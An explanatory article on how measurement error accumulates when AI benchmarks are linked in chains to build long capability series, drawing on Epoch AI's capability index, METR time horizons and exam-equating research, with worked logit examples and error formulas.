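# Error accumulation along long chains of linked AI benchmarks

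## Why long AI capability series depend on chains of benchmarks

A long AI capability series tracks the capability of AI models over many years on a single numerical scale. Researchers use such series to measure the speed of progress, look for accelerations and make forecasts. No single benchmark covers the whole period, so researchers link many benchmarks, most of which overlap only with those closest to them in time. Each link introduces some error, and how these errors combine along the chain determines how far back the series can support a comparison.

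A benchmark is a test made up of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. In WinoGrande, published in 2019, the model chooses which of two words fills a gap in a sentence, which takes a little common sense. FrontierMath, published in 2024, consists of mathematics problems up to research level.

### Why one test covers only a few years

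Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes three regimes of benchmark performance. A model far too weak for a benchmark scores no better than guessing, which often means 0%, or 25% if every question has four options. A model of about the right strength scores in the middle, where a better model gets a visibly better score. A model far too strong scores near 100%, or a little lower if the answer key contains mistakes. Two models at the bottom, or two at the top, get similar scores even when one is much better. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them, which usually happens within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*.

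A benchmark becomes less useful for distinguishing the strongest models even before it saturates. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, used question-by-question results to estimate how informative five benchmarks are about models of different capability. Each benchmark was most informative somewhere below the 90th percentile of the models tested on it, and least informative about the models at the very top. Benchmarks can also fail to distinguish weak models. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), most of the tasks separated mid-tier models well, and several also separated the best ones, but none did much to separate very weak models.

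GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, would score 0% on FrontierMath, and so would its clearly weaker predecessor GPT, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They also expect OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 both to ace WinoGrande. Models have since advanced far beyond o3. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal language in 30 hours. Running GPT-2 on FrontierMath or Claude Fable 5.2 on WinoGrande would not help compare the two models. GPT-2 would score 0%, and Claude Fable 5.2 would score near the maximum, where mistakes in the answer key can decide the last point or two.

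So the comparison has to use the models and tests in between. A link is an estimated conversion between the scales of two benchmarks, based on the models tested on both (the link's overlapping models). A chain is a sequence of links that connects two benchmarks with few or no usable models in common.

### Capability, difficulty and slope

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put models and benchmarks on one scale with a short formula:

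score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the capability of the model, one number per model, much as a chess rating is one number per player. D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and it lies on the same scale, so that a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores climb as capability passes difficulty. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, and one that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallow one. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. (Further on, the letter σ stands for something unrelated, the size of the offset error in a link.)

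Ho and colleagues deliberately simplify by describing each model with one number, to see how well the simplest version would work. Their formula resembles item response theory, the standard statistical method for analyzing school exams, but it uses whole-benchmark scores instead of answers to single questions. This allows a wider choice of benchmarks, since many developers publish only total scores.

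The dataset contains 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 cells, so about four in five are empty. AI benchmark data are normally this sparse, which is why the formula is needed.

### The free zero and the free unit

Adding 1 to every capability C and every difficulty D leaves each C − D unchanged, so the formula predicts the same scores. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. The scores therefore don't determine the zero of the scale or the size of its unit, so researchers have to choose both, just as people chose 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water. An anchor is a model or benchmark whose value researchers fix by choice.

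Ho and colleagues anchor their scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Fixing these two values leaves 253 free parameters out of 255 (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes). On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. Frontier models gained about 0.55 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. From here on, "capability unit" means one unit on this scale.

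Epoch AI also runs a continuously updated series on the same principle, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI's *Overview* describes as a combination of 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI anchors the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, which fixes both its zero and its unit. Only differences between ECI values are meaningful. The same two models lie about 0.84 apart on the paper's scale, so one capability unit equals roughly 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that the two anchor models have no uncertainty. This is because their values were chosen, and the uncertainty in measuring them appears elsewhere on the scale.

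Earlier index values can change because Epoch refits the whole index as new scores come in. Epoch also changed its statistical method in November 2026, which shifted scores by about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

The ECI's published slopes show how much the useful range differs between benchmarks. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4: ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with slope 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with slope 0.08. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 126 and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, at 174. On the ARC-AGI curve, their expected scores are about 2% and above 99%, so less than four years of progress exceeds the range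 the test can measure well. On WeirdML, they are roughly 18% and 91%. A benchmark with a shallower slope covers a wider range of capability, but a given difference in capability changes its score less, so the same amount of noise in the score causes a larger error in the capability estimate.

### A worked example

Chaining is easiest to follow in logits. The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is about 1, 88% about 2 and 95% about 3. The logit undoes the logistic function and turns the S-curve into a straight line:

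logit(score) = α(C − D)

Suppose there are three benchmarks, Easy, Middle and Hard, all with slope 1. One model, Old, was tested only on Easy, and another, New, only on Hard. Six other models link their results.

| Model | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30% | – | – |
| P | 90% | 50% | – |
| Q | 80% | 25% | – |
| R | 70% | 25% | – |
| X | – | 88% | 25% |
| Y | – | 80% | 20% |
| Z | – | 92% | 35% |
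| New | – | – | 60% |

P, Q and R are the overlapping models of the first link. P scores 2.2 logits on Easy and 0 on Middle. P's capability is the same in both cases, so the drop of 2.2 estimates how much harder Middle is than Easy. The drop is 2.5 for Q and 1.9 for R. The average of the three drops, 2.2, is the offset between Easy and Middle. X, Y and Z are the overlapping models of the second link. Their drops are 3.1, 2.8 and 3.1, so the offset for that link is the average, 3.0.

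Let Easy be the anchor, with difficulty 0. Middle then has difficulty 2.2, and Hard has 2.2 + 3.0 = 5.2. Old's 30% on Easy is −0.8 logits, so its capability is −0.8. New's 60% on Hard is 0.4 logits, so its capability is 5.2 + 0.4 = 5.6. New is therefore 6.4 units ahead of Old, although no model in the table took all three tests and Old and New had no test in common.

An error in either offset changes the estimate of New's lead by the same amount. If the second offset is really 2.7, the lead shrinks by 0.3, however carefully anyone tested Old and New. Testing both on the same benchmark would hardly have served as a check, because with these numbers the formula predicts that Old would get about one question in 400 right on Hard and New would miss about one in 270 on Easy.

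In a similar real example from Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting scores 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath, a drop of 2.7 logits. Real benchmarks have different slopes, though, so each logit difference must be divided by the benchmark's slope to convert it to the common scale. A link therefore consists of an offset and a ratio of units, and either can be wrong.

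Logits also show why scores near 0% or 100% are poor data. A score of 99% is 4.6 logits and one of 99.9% is 6.9, so a gap of less than one percentage point can be larger in logits than the whole step from Easy to Middle. A score of 100% has no finite logit. Epoch AI lowers such scores to 99.9% before fitting, and Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of cut-off affects the index.

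### Fitting everything at once

The paper and the ECI still depend on the chain, even though both fit all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from all the scores instead of adding offsets by hand.

A joint fit still relies on X, Y and Z alone to place the far end of the scale, as the hand calculation did. In the table's example, suppose the fit sets both the difficulty of Hard and New's capability 0.5 too high. New's predicted score on Hard is still 60%, because it depends only on the difference between the two. Old, P, Q and R never took Hard, so their predicted scores don't change either. The misfit appears only in the Hard scores of X, Y and Z.

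Without the scores that link Old to New, the table would split into two parts, each with its own arbitrary zero and unit. The software would still return a figure for New's lead over Old, because Ho and colleagues add a small penalty on large values that determines whatever the data don't. But that figure would come from the penalty and the anchor, not from any evidence about the size of the lead.

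Several benchmarks are in use at any one time, so many routes usually link two distant tests. A joint fit combines these routes and gives more weight to the informative ones, but it can't create a route that bypasses the benchmarks in between. Even where an old and a new test share some models, the direct comparison may be uninformative. *The Price of Intelligence* compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models they share and found only one negative correlation, between GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems from 2021, and a recent mathematics benchmark. That pair shared eleven models, and the paper treats anything under twenty as evidence in neither direction, which seems right.

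Ho and colleagues drop every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link benchmarks together. Their main analysis starts in 2023 because earlier data are sparse. Epoch AI is stricter for the current ECI, requiring each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, the range where scores are informative about capability.

### Equating and linking

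Exam boards faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In the First World War, the US Army needed comparable versions of its Army Alpha intelligence test. The field that grew out of such work distinguishes two tasks, and *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) explains the difference.

Equating applies to alternate forms of one exam, such as the spring and autumn papers. Exam writers build both forms to the same specification, and equating corrects for any unintended difference in difficulty, which makes the scores interchangeable. The requirements are strict. The forms must measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability, and it must not matter to any candidate which form they sit. The conversion must be the same whichever group of candidates it is based on, and it must work equally well in both directions. Moses treats these requirements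 as ideals that real programmes only approach.

Linking also covers tests that differ by design, but the links are weaker. Conversion tables between the SAT and the ACT, the two American college admission tests, have been published for decades. The correct table differs for women and men, largely because mathematics made up half of the SAT total in the comparison but only a quarter of the ACT total. The closest parallel to an AI capability series is a vertical scale, which chains together tests for successive school grades, each harder than the last. Moses reports that the growth measured on such a scale depends on the choice of method, and that scores from different grades' tests are not interchangeable.

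AI benchmarks are like the SAT and the ACT, but harder to link. The abilities they test can be as different as filling gaps in sentences and solving research mathematics. Testing conditions also vary, because many of the scores in the paper come from outside sources that ran different models with different supporting software. The conversion between benchmarks also depends on which models are tested. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tend to do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images, while Gemini models tend to do the opposite. A link between those two benchmarks based on Anthropic's models would therefore differ from one based on Google's.

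## How much error one link between two benchmarks carries

A link can be wrong in its offset or in its ratio of units. Offset error is error in the estimate of how much harder one benchmark is than the next. Its standard deviation, σ, is roughly the size of a typical error. Unit error is error in converting the size of a step on one benchmark's scale to the next benchmark's scale. Its typical size, s, is a proportion, so if s is 0.05, the conversion typically makes steps about 5% too large or too small. Both errors arise because a model's score on a test is rarely the exact score that its capability predicts, and a link has only a few models over which to average out these differences.

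### Why scores miss their predictions

A link between two benchmarks carries error partly because each benchmark has a limited number of questions, and another batch of similar questions would give a slightly different score. If a model has the same chance p of answering each of n questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 50%, that is 5 percentage points for 100 questions and 2.2 for 500. For the roughly 16,000 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, it is 0.4 percentage points.

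Ho and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0098 for their formula, so it typically misses a benchmark score by about 10 percentage points. The limited number of questions would account for only about a quarter of that squared error on a 100-question test, and about a twentieth on a 500-question test.

Chance differences between runs of the same test explain even less. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how stable language models' reasoning is, broke down the variation in question-by-question results. Repeat runs accounted for 0.6% of the variation when the study compared models and 1.2% when it compared reasoning strategies. Question difficulty accounted for far more, and so did how well a particular system suited a particular benchmark or question. About a quarter of the variation remained unexplained.

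Most of the noise in a link therefore probably comes from specificity, a model's tendency to do better or worse on one test than its general level predicts. The Claude models' strength in software repair is an example. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rated each test-taker on four skills instead of one capability, which predicted left-out scores much better. Part of the gain may come from the human test-takers in the data, whose strengths differ sharply from those of AI models.

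A handful of tasks can shift a result. METR, a research organization, estimates AI models' 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated the horizons without the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total. Most models' horizons stayed within 5% to 10% of their earlier values, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to about 7. Almost all of its advantage on the public tasks came from five tasks that METR uses from RE-Bench, a benchmark of optimization work in AI research. Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually strong at this kind of work.

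Test conditions also add noise. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a switch to different software for running the tests. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's estimated time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Of the five models compared, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower with the new software, but METR found only very minor differences when it ran three models on an updated set of tasks.

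### From one model's noise to the offset error

Let τ be the standard deviation of one model's noise on one test, from all these sources together, in capability units. An overlapping model has noise on both tests. The difference between its two results, once both are on the common scale, therefore has variance τ² + τ² = 2τ². Averaging over k overlapping models with independent noise divides the variance by k, and the square root gives the offset error of the link:

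σ = τ√(2/k)

With τ = 0.2 and eight overlapping models, σ is 0.2 × √(2/8) = 0.1 capability units. This is about two months of frontier progress at 0.55 units a year, or 2.4 ECI points. The examples below use this value. Halving the error takes four times as many overlapping models.

We can estimate τ from the table with Easy, Middle and Hard. The drops of P, Q and R between Easy and Middle were 2.2, 2.5 and 1.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Dividing by √2 gives a τ of about 0.2, so the offset of 2.2 has an error of about 0.2 × √(2/3) = 0.16. With only three models, the estimate of τ is rough.

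The ECI suggests that 0.2 is about right for a benchmark with a shallow slope and pessimistic for one with a steep slope. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's noise separately, starting from the assumption that it is typically around 10 percentage points for a model scoring 50%. At a score of 50%, each additional ECI point raises the score by a quarter of the slope, so noise of 10 percentage points corresponds to 5 ECI points (0.21 capability units) on WeirdML and 1.9 ECI points (0.08 units) on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope.

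Some estimates are much lower. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a 2026 forum post, calculates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would determine a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, or 0.03 capability units. But the post estimates the noise from the gaps between a fitted curve and the scores it was fitted to, and those gaps are smaller than the gaps for new scores would be.

The number of overlapping models is often small and hard to increase afterwards. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models when it updated its tasks. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some (such as GPT-2 and GPT-3) would have needed major changes to the supporting software, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. The overlap can be much larger within a single benchmark. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, linked subsets of one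 benchmark's questions through models that had all answered every question. Exam researchers call this common-person linking, and it is rarely possible on that scale with human candidates or across many AI benchmarks. In the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's data, only 6% of the pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores.

The formula also assumes that the models' misses are independent. Models from one developer have similar training, so they tend to miss in the same direction. If the drops of any two overlapping models have a correlation of ρ, the offset error becomes

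σ = τ√(2(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k)

With ρ = 0.3, eight models give an error of 0.18 instead of 0.1, and no number of models can bring it below 0.15. A few models from different developers can therefore give a smaller error than many models from one developer.

Small or clustered sets of models can also make question-level analysis unreliable. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. The estimation methods that can handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings when there were few models or their capabilities didn't follow a normal distribution.

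### What saturation does to a link

So far τ has been the noise in a score near 50%. Near the top of a benchmark, one percentage point corresponds to many more logits, so the same error in the score means a much larger error in estimated capability.

Statisticians express this as information, the inverse of the variance of an estimate. Suppose a benchmark has n equally hard questions and a slope of 1, and a model has probability p of answering each question correctly. The variance of the model's score is p(1 − p)/n, and the S-curve rises by p(1 − p) per logit. Dividing the standard deviation of the score by this steepness gives an error of 1/√(n·p(1 − p)) logits. The information is therefore n·p(1 − p), and each question contributes p(1 − p), which is largest when the model has an even chance of getting it right.

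| Logits above the benchmark's difficulty | Expected score | p(1 − p) | Reduction in information | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1× | 1× |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4× | 1.5× |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 5.5× | 2.4× |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 14× | 3.8× |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 38× | 6.1× |

A benchmark would need about 550 questions to measure a model 3 logits above its difficulty as precisely as 100 questions measure a model at its difficulty. It would need almost 3,800 for a model 5 logits above.

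Extra questions don't remove the noise from specificity, so it matters whether that noise follows the same pattern. Epoch AI assumes it does. In the ECI, the noise in a score shrinks in proportion to √(p(1 − p)) as the score approaches 0% or 100%, which gives the same factors as in the table. *A benchmark is a sensor* assumes constant noise, and finds that a score of 95% on FrontierMath's hardest tier would determine a model's ECI only to within 4 points, compared with 0.75 at a score of 50%. Under Epoch AI's assumption, the 4 points would be about 1.7. The post notes that scores vary less near the ends of the curve, so 4 is probably too high.

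Scores near the ceiling can also mislead if the S-curve has the wrong shape there. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures strongly affect the fit. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve its record, yet its estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper.

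Near the floor, the loss of information is the same if models can't gain points by guessing and worse if they can. On a question with four options, a model 3 logits below the question's difficulty gives about an eighth as much information as on an equally hard open-ended question, because most of its correct answers are lucky guesses. New benchmarks often have mostly low scores, and Ho and colleagues suspect that this led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest ones.

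A direct link across many years is therefore weak. If two benchmarks are 10 logits apart and have slopes as steep as ARC-AGI's, a model halfway between them scores 99.3% on the old test and 0.7% on the new one. Frontier models cover that distance in less than four years. With eight such models, the offset error is 0.61 instead of 0.1. Adding a test halfway between the two benchmarks replaces this link with two links of 5 logits each. The models that connect each pair of tests can then score about 92% on the older test and 8% on the newer one. With eight models per link, each link has an error of 0.19, and the two errors combine to 0.27 if they are independent.

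Part of this improvement comes from using 16 overlapping models instead of eight. With four models per link, or eight in total, the combined error is 0.38, still well below 0.61. But for tests only 6 logits apart, splitting eight models between two links would give a slightly larger error (0.26) than using all eight for a direct link (0.24). An intermediate test helps when the gap between the two tests is wide, or when the intermediate test brings in additional models.

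The scores needed to link two benchmarks directly often don't exist. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab identifies eight older question-answering benchmarks whose latest results come from models released in mid-2024 or earlier. Most of those models already scored around 90%, and the data include no frontier model scores for any of the eight.

### Costa's audit of two links

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested two real links for errors in the ratio of units. For each link, Costa fitted a straight line to the overlapping models' scores:

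g(new score) = a + b × g(old score) + noise

Here g is a transformation such as the logarithm or the logit. If the slope b is 1, the new version only shifts every model's score up or down by the same amount on the transformed scale. With any other slope, it also stretches or compresses the differences between models.

The first link connects two versions of METR's time horizon, 1.0 and 1.1. For the new version, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Costa compared the logarithms of the horizons of seven models and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. At a slope of 1.206, when the horizon doubles on the old version, it increases 2.3-fold on the new one.

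The stretch arises because, according to METR's announcement, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Applying Costa's method to the announcement's old and new estimates for seven models gives a slope of about 1.26. METR later corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less. That probably explains much of the difference between 1.26 and 1.206. Measured growth since 2023 is also about 26% faster on the new version, with a doubling time of 131 days instead of 165, though the two trends use somewhat different sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

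The second link connects MMLU to MMLU-Pro and is based on six models. Here the slope depends on how the scores are transformed. On the logit scale it is 0.976, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.793 to 1.159. On the probit scale, which uses a similar S-curve based on the normal distribution, it is 1.043. It is 1.312 with untransformed percentages and 1.984 with logarithms of the scores.

A slope above 1 in percentages is expected when the old test is close to saturation. Going from 85% to 90% on the old test is a step of 0.46 logits, and the same step on a harder test takes a model from 60% to about 70%, which is about twice as many percentage points. Costa considers logit and probit natural choices for scores with a minimum and a maximum, but says this doesn't make either uniquely correct.

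A slope of 0.976 is close to 1, but six models are too few to establish much. Costa calculated the power of each comparison, the probability that it would detect a real departure from a slope of 1 at the usual 5% significance level.

| | Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 | MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Logarithm | Logit |
| Overlapping models | 7 | 6 |
| Slope | 1.206 | 0.976 |
| Departure detectable with 80% power | 0.252 | 0.248 |
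| Power at the observed slope | 63% | 6% |
| Models needed to detect a departure of 10% | 31 | 23 |

Both comparisons reach 80% power only for departures of about 25%. The 6% for MMLU is barely above the 5% false-alarm rate, so the result is compatible with no change of unit, but also with a 20% compression or a 15% stretch. The METR result is statistically significant, but significant results from such small samples tend to exaggerate the effect. The confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.07 for both slopes, so a unit error of roughly 7% is reasonable for links like these.

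The two links aren't typical, however. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the time horizon share most of their tasks, so a model that does unusually well on one will tend to do so on the other. Two unrelated benchmarks would probably give noisier results. MMLU-Pro, by contrast, has different questions and answer options from MMLU and demands more reasoning, so Costa presents the comparison as a stress test, not as evidence that the two measure the same thing.

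Costa also acknowledges that both samples are small and observational, and that the method treats the old scores as free of error. Random error in the old scores would usually make the estimated slope too low, so correcting for it would tend to raise the METR figure further above 1.

A unit error matters more the further a model is from the average capability of the overlapping models, where the offset is best known. At d capability units from that average, the link's error is √(σ² + (s·d)²), where σ is the offset error at the average and s is the unit error. With σ = 0.1 and s = 0.07, the link's error is 0.10 at the average, 0.12 one unit away and 0.17 two units away.

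The requirements of 23 and 31 models assume the same noise and spread of old scores as in Costa's samples. A wider spread would reduce these numbers, because doubling the spread halves the error in the slope, which would otherwise take roughly four times as many models. Costa therefore recommends choosing overlapping models from across the old score range and from different model families. Saturation limits this spread. If only scores between 10% and 90% are usable, a benchmark covers 4.4 logits, so two benchmarks 3 logits apart share only 1.4 logits of usable range.

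## Why independent link errors add up like a random walk

A chain's total error depends on the size of the error in each link and on how the errors combine. The simplest model is a random walk, a running sum of independent errors with mean zero. Its typical size grows with the square root of the number of links, here called n. The argument has four premises:

1. The distance between the first and last benchmarks is the sum of all the offsets between them.
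2. Each estimated offset is the true offset plus an error with standard deviation σ.
3. The errors have mean zero.
4. The errors are independent of one another.

The offsets along a chain add up. In the worked example, Hard was 2.2 + 3.0 = 5.2 units harder than Easy, and a fourth benchmark would add a third term. The offsets must all be in the same unit. *IRT Methods for Chain and Multiple Equating* (Battauz, 2011) gives the general formula for exams, which multiplies each offset by the unit ratios of all later links before adding it. If those ratios are known exactly, the calculation is as simple as the sum in the example.

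If link errors have a mean of zero, overestimates and underestimates would balance out over many estimates of the same link, each made with a new set of similar models. Errors that lean in one direction add up faster, in proportion to n. If link errors are independent, an overestimate in one link does not help predict the error in the next.

For two links with errors e₁ and e₂, the square of the total error is e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂. The first two terms average σ² each. The last term averages zero, because the average product of two independent errors is the product of their averages. The variance of the total is therefore 2σ². Each further link adds another σ², which gives nσ² for n links, and the typical error is the square root of this:

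typical error of the chain = σ√n

With σ = 0.1, nine links have a typical error of 0.3 capability units. This is about 7 ECI points, or half a year of frontier progress at 0.55 units a year. Independent errors partly cancel, whereas nine errors of 0.1 in the same direction would add up to 0.9. Each extra link adds less to the typical error than the one before. A tenth link raises it only from 0.30 to 0.32, and it takes 36 links to reach 0.6.

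A sum of many independent errors roughly follows a normal distribution, so about one nine-link chain in three is wrong by more than the typical error of 0.3 units. About one in twenty is wrong by more than 0.6 units, which is more than a year of progress.

Real links differ in quality, but their variances still add, so a single bad link can dominate the total. Suppose eight links have an error of 0.1 each and the ninth has an error of 0.61, like the direct link between two distant benchmarks described earlier. The chain's error is then √(8 × 0.1² + 0.61²) = 0.67. Removing all error from the eight good links would lower it only to 0.61.

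### When neighbouring links use the same models

Independence is the premise most open to doubt, because neighbouring links always share a benchmark. Suppose that P, in the worked example, scored 0.3 logits lower on Middle than its capability predicts. Its drop from Easy to Middle then looks 0.3 logits too large. If P is also an overlapping model for the next link, its drop from Middle to Hard looks 0.3 logits too small. These two errors cancel, so P's total drop from Easy to Hard is unaffected.

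How much of the noise cancels depends on how many models the two links share. As before, each link has k overlapping models, and each result has independent noise with standard deviation τ. A link's error is the average noise on its older benchmark minus the average noise on its newer one, and each average has variance τ²/k.

If neighbouring links have no models in common, no error terms cancel. Each of the n links contributes two independent averages, so the variance of the chain is 2nτ²/k. With σ² = 2τ²/k, this equals nσ², which is the square-root law.

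If neighbouring links share half their models, the noise of those k/2 models on the middle benchmark cancels. The noise of the k/2 models that only the older link uses and the k/2 that only the newer link uses remains. These k results each have weight 1/k, so together they contribute k × τ²/k² = τ²/k to the variance. A chain of n links has n − 1 middle benchmarks, and the two end benchmarks also contribute τ²/k each, so the total variance is (n + 1)τ²/k.

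If all links use the same models, the noise on the middle benchmarks cancels. Only the noise at the two ends remains, so the variance is 2τ²/k however long the chain is.

With τ = 0.2 and eight models per link, the typical errors in capability units are:

| Links | No models in common | Half in common | Same models throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
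| 9 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

Having half the models in common makes the error of a long chain about 30% smaller, but the error still grows with the square root of the chain's length.

Models can also stay the same for several links and then change. If one set of eight models is used for the first three links, a second set for the next three and a third for the last three, the nine links contain only three independent steps. The error is 0.17, the same as for three links with no models in common. The error therefore grows when the set of models changes, not simply because benchmarks are added.

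The noise cancels only if both links use the same result on the middle benchmark. If one link takes a model's score from its developer and the next takes it from an outside tester with different software, any difference between the two scores stays in the total.

Exam researchers have to allow for the same effect. In *Impact of Degrees of Postsmoothing on Long-Term Equated Scale Score Accuracy*, Kim, Kim and Moses (2020) simulated chains of up to eleven equatings. They drew a new sample of candidates for each equating because dependence between successive equatings would have made the accumulated error look too small.

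A real exam may show the cancellation. In *Equating Test Scores with Different Linkage Plans Using IRT Observed-Score Equating*, Wiberg linked four administrations of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test, a college admission test. One route went directly from the newest to the oldest, two went through one administration in between, and one went through both. The standard errors were similar for all four routes, which Wiberg attributes to the similarity of the four score distributions. Cancellation probably helped too, because the same 40 questions linked all four administrations, and common questions link exams in the way that overlapping models link AI benchmarks. The cancellation was not complete in Wiberg's simulations, where the direct link had the smallest errors in every scenario and the longest chain had the largest.

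### Why AI chains have few models in common

To belong to two neighbouring links, a model needs informative scores on three successive benchmarks. If informative means between 10% and 90%, the easiest and hardest of the three can be at most 4.4 logits apart. Easy and Hard are 5.2 logits apart, so no model can belong to both links. P, the strongest model in the first link, has an expected score of about 5% on Hard, and Y, the weakest in the second, has an expected score of about 97% on Easy.

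The speed of AI progress determines how long a set of models remains useful. For benchmarks as steep as ARC-AGI, 4.4 logits span about 21 ECI points, which frontier models gain in about 1.6 years. If new benchmarks are much more than ten points harder than the ones they replace, each link needs its own models. For benchmarks as shallow as WeirdML, 4.4 logits span about 55 points, or just over four years of progress, so the same model can be used for more links.

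Testing old models on every new benchmark would help little, because most would score close to zero and, as METR found, researchers can no longer run some of them. Fast turnover therefore makes the links in a long AI chain less likely to share models, and the error grows fastest when they share none.

Over shorter periods, counting every AI benchmark as an independent step would overstate the error. Every model in Ho and colleagues' data has scores on at least four benchmarks, so many neighbouring links have models in common. But the models that link the benchmarks of 2019 differ from those that link the benchmarks of 2026, and no amount of overlap within each period removes the changes of models in between.

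Different models from the same developer can also make neighbouring links dependent. Earlier, a correlation of 0.3 between models' misses raised the error of a single link from 0.1 to 0.18. Nine such links have an error of 0.53 if each uses a different developer's models. The error falls to about 0.30 if all nine use one developer's models and its newer models have the same strengths and weaknesses on each middle benchmark as its older ones. The noise these models share then cancels at every middle benchmark, even if no model appears in two links. Keeping the mix of developers steady along the chain therefore helps, as long as their models' particular strengths last from one generation to the next.

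### How exam researchers came to the same law

Testing theory treated accumulated error as a problem well before anyone linked AI benchmarks. Guo (2010), in *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings*, derived a standard error for a whole series of equatings. It applies to three common methods that convert scores with a straight line, in programmes where different groups of candidates take different forms with some questions in common. The formula is recursive, so it updates the accumulated error after each new equating, and it needs only summary statistics from past administrations. For a chain of offsets with independent errors, the update is very simple. If Vₙ is the variance after n links, then

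Vₙ = Vₙ₋₁ + σ²

and starting from V₀ = 0 gives nσ².

Guo warns that after many equatings the accumulated error may no longer be negligible compared with the standard error of measurement, the typical error in one candidate's score. The equivalent for AI benchmarks is τ, the noise in one model's result on one test. After n links with k overlapping models each, the chain's error is τ√(2n/k), which equals τ when n = k/2. With eight overlapping models per link, this takes only four links. Exam programmes can usually build much longer chains before reaching that point, because they have far more candidates per link than AI researchers have models. Kim and colleagues used samples of 4,000, close to the size of the real samples.

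Dorans and Haberman (2011), in *Sources of Score Scale Inconsistency*, similarly argue that even in well-run programmes, with large, representative samples and nearly identical forms, small random variations from one form to the next can add up over time to substantial shifts in score conversions. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift*, also attribute changes in SAT score conversions to a random walk.

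As Moses explains, standard errors of this kind usually cover random variation in which candidates took the tests, but treat the tests, the questions and the analyst's decisions as fixed. Similarly, the σ of an AI link doesn't cover the choice between logits and another transformation, or the choice of which scores to exclude, so errors from these choices are in addition to σ.

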